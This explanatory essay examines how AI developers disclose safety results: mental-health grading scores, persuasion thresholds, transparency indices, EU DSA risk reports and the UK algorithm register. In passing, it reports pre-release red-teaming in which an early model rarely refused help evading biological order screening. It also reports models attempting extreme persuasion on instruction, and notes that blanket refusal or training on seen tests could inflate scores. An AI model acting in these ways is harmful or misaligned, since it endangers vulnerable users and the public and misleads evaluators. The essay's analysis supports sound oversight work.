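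The tests work by automated grading. A language model reads each answer and decides whether it contains anything that OpenAI's policies forbid, and the score is the share of answers that pass. OpenAI also published figures for how often its models did what its guidelines asked. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives the results for the updated GPT-5 and the version before it:

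| Subject | Previous version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

These are difficult cases, so the low scores do not mean that the old model failed half of all emotional conversations. But people had used that model for weeks before OpenAI published the scores, alongside much better ones for the newer model. A reporting standard would be most useful in the weeks before a fix, when the company has no improvement to report.

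OpenAI has since published a worse result without also reporting a fix. In its July 2026 card for a new voice model, the emotional reliance score fell from 0.88 to 0.82, while the mental health score stayed at 0.90 and the self-harm score rose from 0.89 to 0.96. Failures on emotional reliance therefore rose by half, from 12% to 18% of test conversations. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance if each model was tested on 100 conversations, but almost certainly not if each was tested on 1,000.

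OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the decline, but readers can't tell whether 0.82 was good enough because they don't know the minimum acceptable score. If OpenAI had announced a minimum of 0.85 beforehand, the old voice model would have passed, but OpenAI would have had to delay the new one. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says it tests the model without extra safeguards to ensure that its behaviour "meets our safety bar", but it doesn't give a number for the bar in that passage.

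The card also shows how hard it is to follow progress over time. The main measure is now the "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare the scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test data change. It runs some older models on the new tests, so readers can compare two or three versions at once, but they can't use the cards to trace a trend from 2025 to 2026.

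A fixed public test would help with this. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents one that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The test covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, and other developers and researchers can use it. The October card for two smaller models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on it. But developers can train a model to do well on a test they have seen, so outside testers would also need some unpublished questions.

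Anthropic tests single messages as well as longer conversations. It sorts messages about suicide and self-harm into three groups: clearly dangerous requests, harmless ones (such as questions about prevention research), and ambiguous ones (such as requests that might be for fiction). Including harmless messages matters because a chatbot could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing to discuss suicide at all.

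In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. It released the model after largely dealing with the problem through the system prompt on claude.ai, the instructions its chatbot receives before every conversation. That may have been enough for claude.ai users, but other companies that build products on the model write their own instructions, so their users would not automatically get the same protection.

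Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. Comparing each model with the previous one can hide a slow decline. If five releases in a row each scored one percentage point lower than the one before, every result could be called "comparable" even though the score had fallen by five points overall.

According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed its launch thresholds for child safety. Such thresholds can hold up a release, but an outsider who knows only that the model passed can't judge how strict they were. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), an outside review, rated an earlier Gemini product for teenagers "high" risk, partly because it lacked mental health support.

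### How the companies treat persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, treated persuasion as a possible reason to hold back a model, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would instead deal with it through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. The November 2026 assessment quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has three categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

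The framework now covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defined in 2025 as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Leaving persuasion out of it is defensible, because nobody can say how persuasive a chatbot must be to do damage on that scale. Having no public threshold for persuasion anywhere else is harder to defend, because researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts someone's opinion, as the AI Security Institute did in 2025, even if they can't work out how that affects an election.

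OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks including harmful manipulation. But the full assessment goes to the European Commission's AI Office, so the public may learn very little from it.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. If a model reaches it, the company reviews a safety case before launch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on manipulation, which includes tests by outsiders. However, the threshold applies only to large-scale harm, so a chatbot that talked one lonely user into giving away his savings would fall far below it. Google DeepMind (2026) also calls the threshold "exploratory".

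Anthropic tests several kinds of political harm. In July 2026 it introduced longer test conversations about elections, in which Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than the previous model. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on election integrity, but the difference was within the margin of error. It also got worse at handling long conversations about influence operations, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic separately measured how well a version with less safety training could plan and run a simulated covert campaign, which gives an idea of what the model could do if somebody removed its safeguards.

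The research group FAR.AI runs a simpler test of whether a model will try to persuade people of extreme views when told to. As of August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and two other models tried nearly every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, according to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. In the later round, GPT and Claude improved and Gemini got worse. Google, the company with a formal threshold for manipulation, therefore did worst on willingness to attempt it. The two results are compatible because Google's threshold concerns how much harm a model's persuasive ability could do, but they show that a company's findings depend heavily on what it chooses to test.

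### The Transparency Index

The broadest outside audit of AI companies' disclosure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers from Stanford and other universities. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what it discloses about how it builds its model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

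Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers introduced new indicators in 2025 and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Comparing companies in the same year is more reliable than comparing scores across years.

Companies tended to publish test results but not enough about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. They also said too little about whether test questions had appeared in the training data, which would inflate scores. The researchers found some of the worst gaps in information about how people use the models after release and what effects that has. Most evidence of the IET's four harms would have to come from this information.

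Five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from being highly transparent. If that is right, publishing a ranking can improve the worst reports without producing many good ones.

The index measures disclosure, not safety. A company would earn the same point for disclosing a bad result as for disclosing a good one. This makes sense for a transparency index, but readers could easily mistake a high score for evidence of safety.

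### Risk reports under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a duty that closely resembles what the IET wants. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services every year. These risks include discrimination and other effects on fundamental rights, effects on elections and the protection of children, and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. The companies must also pay for an independent audit and publish reports. Most of the first reports came out in November 2024.

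The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaigners and researchers, reviewed the platforms' reports in March 2025. It found that the platforms wrote mainly about harmful content that users post and too little about their own design, such as the algorithms that choose what people see. It also found that they published too little data to show whether their safety measures worked. The coalition is not neutral, since it wants strict enforcement, but any reader can check whether the reports include this data.

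Platforms have an obvious incentive to focus on users' content, because doing so attributes the harm to users. An AI developer could similarly write a report that dwells on criminals who misuse its chatbot and hardly mentions features that keep lonely people talking. A standard could prevent this by requiring a separate section on the product's effects when it works as designed.

The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. Two months later it reached a preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling could harm users' wellbeing. The NeurIPS statements never had this kind of check. The process is slow, though, since TikTok's first assessment was due in 2023.

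### The UK government's register of algorithms

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies to public bodies that use algorithms, not to the companies that develop them. An official fills in a fixed form that covers what the tool does, who is responsible for it, how it affects decisions, what data it uses and what risks it creates. The government launched the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in February 2024.

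That November, the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the change. The government published a batch of records within weeks, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 in total in January 2025. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, more than a third of the 87 government bodies that responded were already using AI, some for several purposes. The committee's count suggests that many records were missing, although it doesn't give an exact rate of compliance because the standard does not cover every tool.

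The form asks for specific facts, and a completed record gives the public information they could otherwise get only through a freedom of information request. But the duty to complete it is a government policy with no fine attached, so departments had little to fear until journalists and MPs started counting the records.

### What makes a report informative

A good reporting form is therefore not enough. Penalties are not enough either, since the platforms faced large fines and still left out important data. The Commission can hardly punish a company for a vague answer if nobody has defined what counts as a precise one. Fixed measures, which most of the mental health tests lack, would help regulators as well as readers.

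Thresholds also have to be precise and set in advance, because a company that sets the limit after seeing the result can always set it slightly higher. Companies find this difficult even for the catastrophic risks they take most seriously. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November 2026 system card, quotes an estimate that scientists would have needed 15 working days to reproduce some biology work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agrees that the new model did not reach Anthropic's next risk level, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what number would have done so.

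The best single case for outside access is SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, which led OpenAI to change the model before release, something no published score can do. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity group, access to the model three weeks before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers found that an early version, with some safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of biological orders. They told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the launch.

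Clinicians could test for mental health harm in the same way. In three weeks, they could check how a model responds to someone in crisis, but not whether people grow dependent on it over a year.

Penalties mainly affect whether developers publish a report at all. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that critics said it had promised to governments. Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release. California's SB 53 now requires developers of the largest models to publish a report with each new model, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But a company could comply without mentioning most of the harms the IET names.

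Developers also need a way to admit mistakes in their reports. OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes to the GPT-6 Astra card. In September 2026 it used the list to correct health scores that a faulty test set-up had distorted, so a buyer who had relied on the old scores could see that they were wrong.

### Developers' reasons for saying less

Developers give several reasons for disclosing little, and some are good. Results that would help an attacker, such as details of tests on biological weapons or hacking, should go only to a regulator or an approved tester. That argument hardly applies to emotional reliance, because knowing that a chatbot fails 18% of difficult conversations about loneliness would not help an attacker.

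Companies also fear that people will misread the numbers. A newspaper could easily turn an 18% failure rate on deliberately hard cases into a false claim that ChatGPT harms nearly one user in five. But a company can publish a score with a warning about how to read it, as OpenAI has done.

Google said it delayed the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was experimental, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. But members of the public were already using the model, and calling the release experimental did not change their risk. Google's reason would make sense for a test with a few hundred volunteers. A standard could require the report as soon as the public can use a product.

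Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some facts than others. A competitor could learn a lot from a description of training data or methods, but much less from the number of crisis conversations a model mishandled. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a large company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may reward openness more than the public does.

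Companies that fear being sued over a candid incident report have the same reason to keep test results private. But withholding them also carries a legal risk. US states have accused OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds, and a company that had published its tests, with their limits, would be better placed to answer such a charge.
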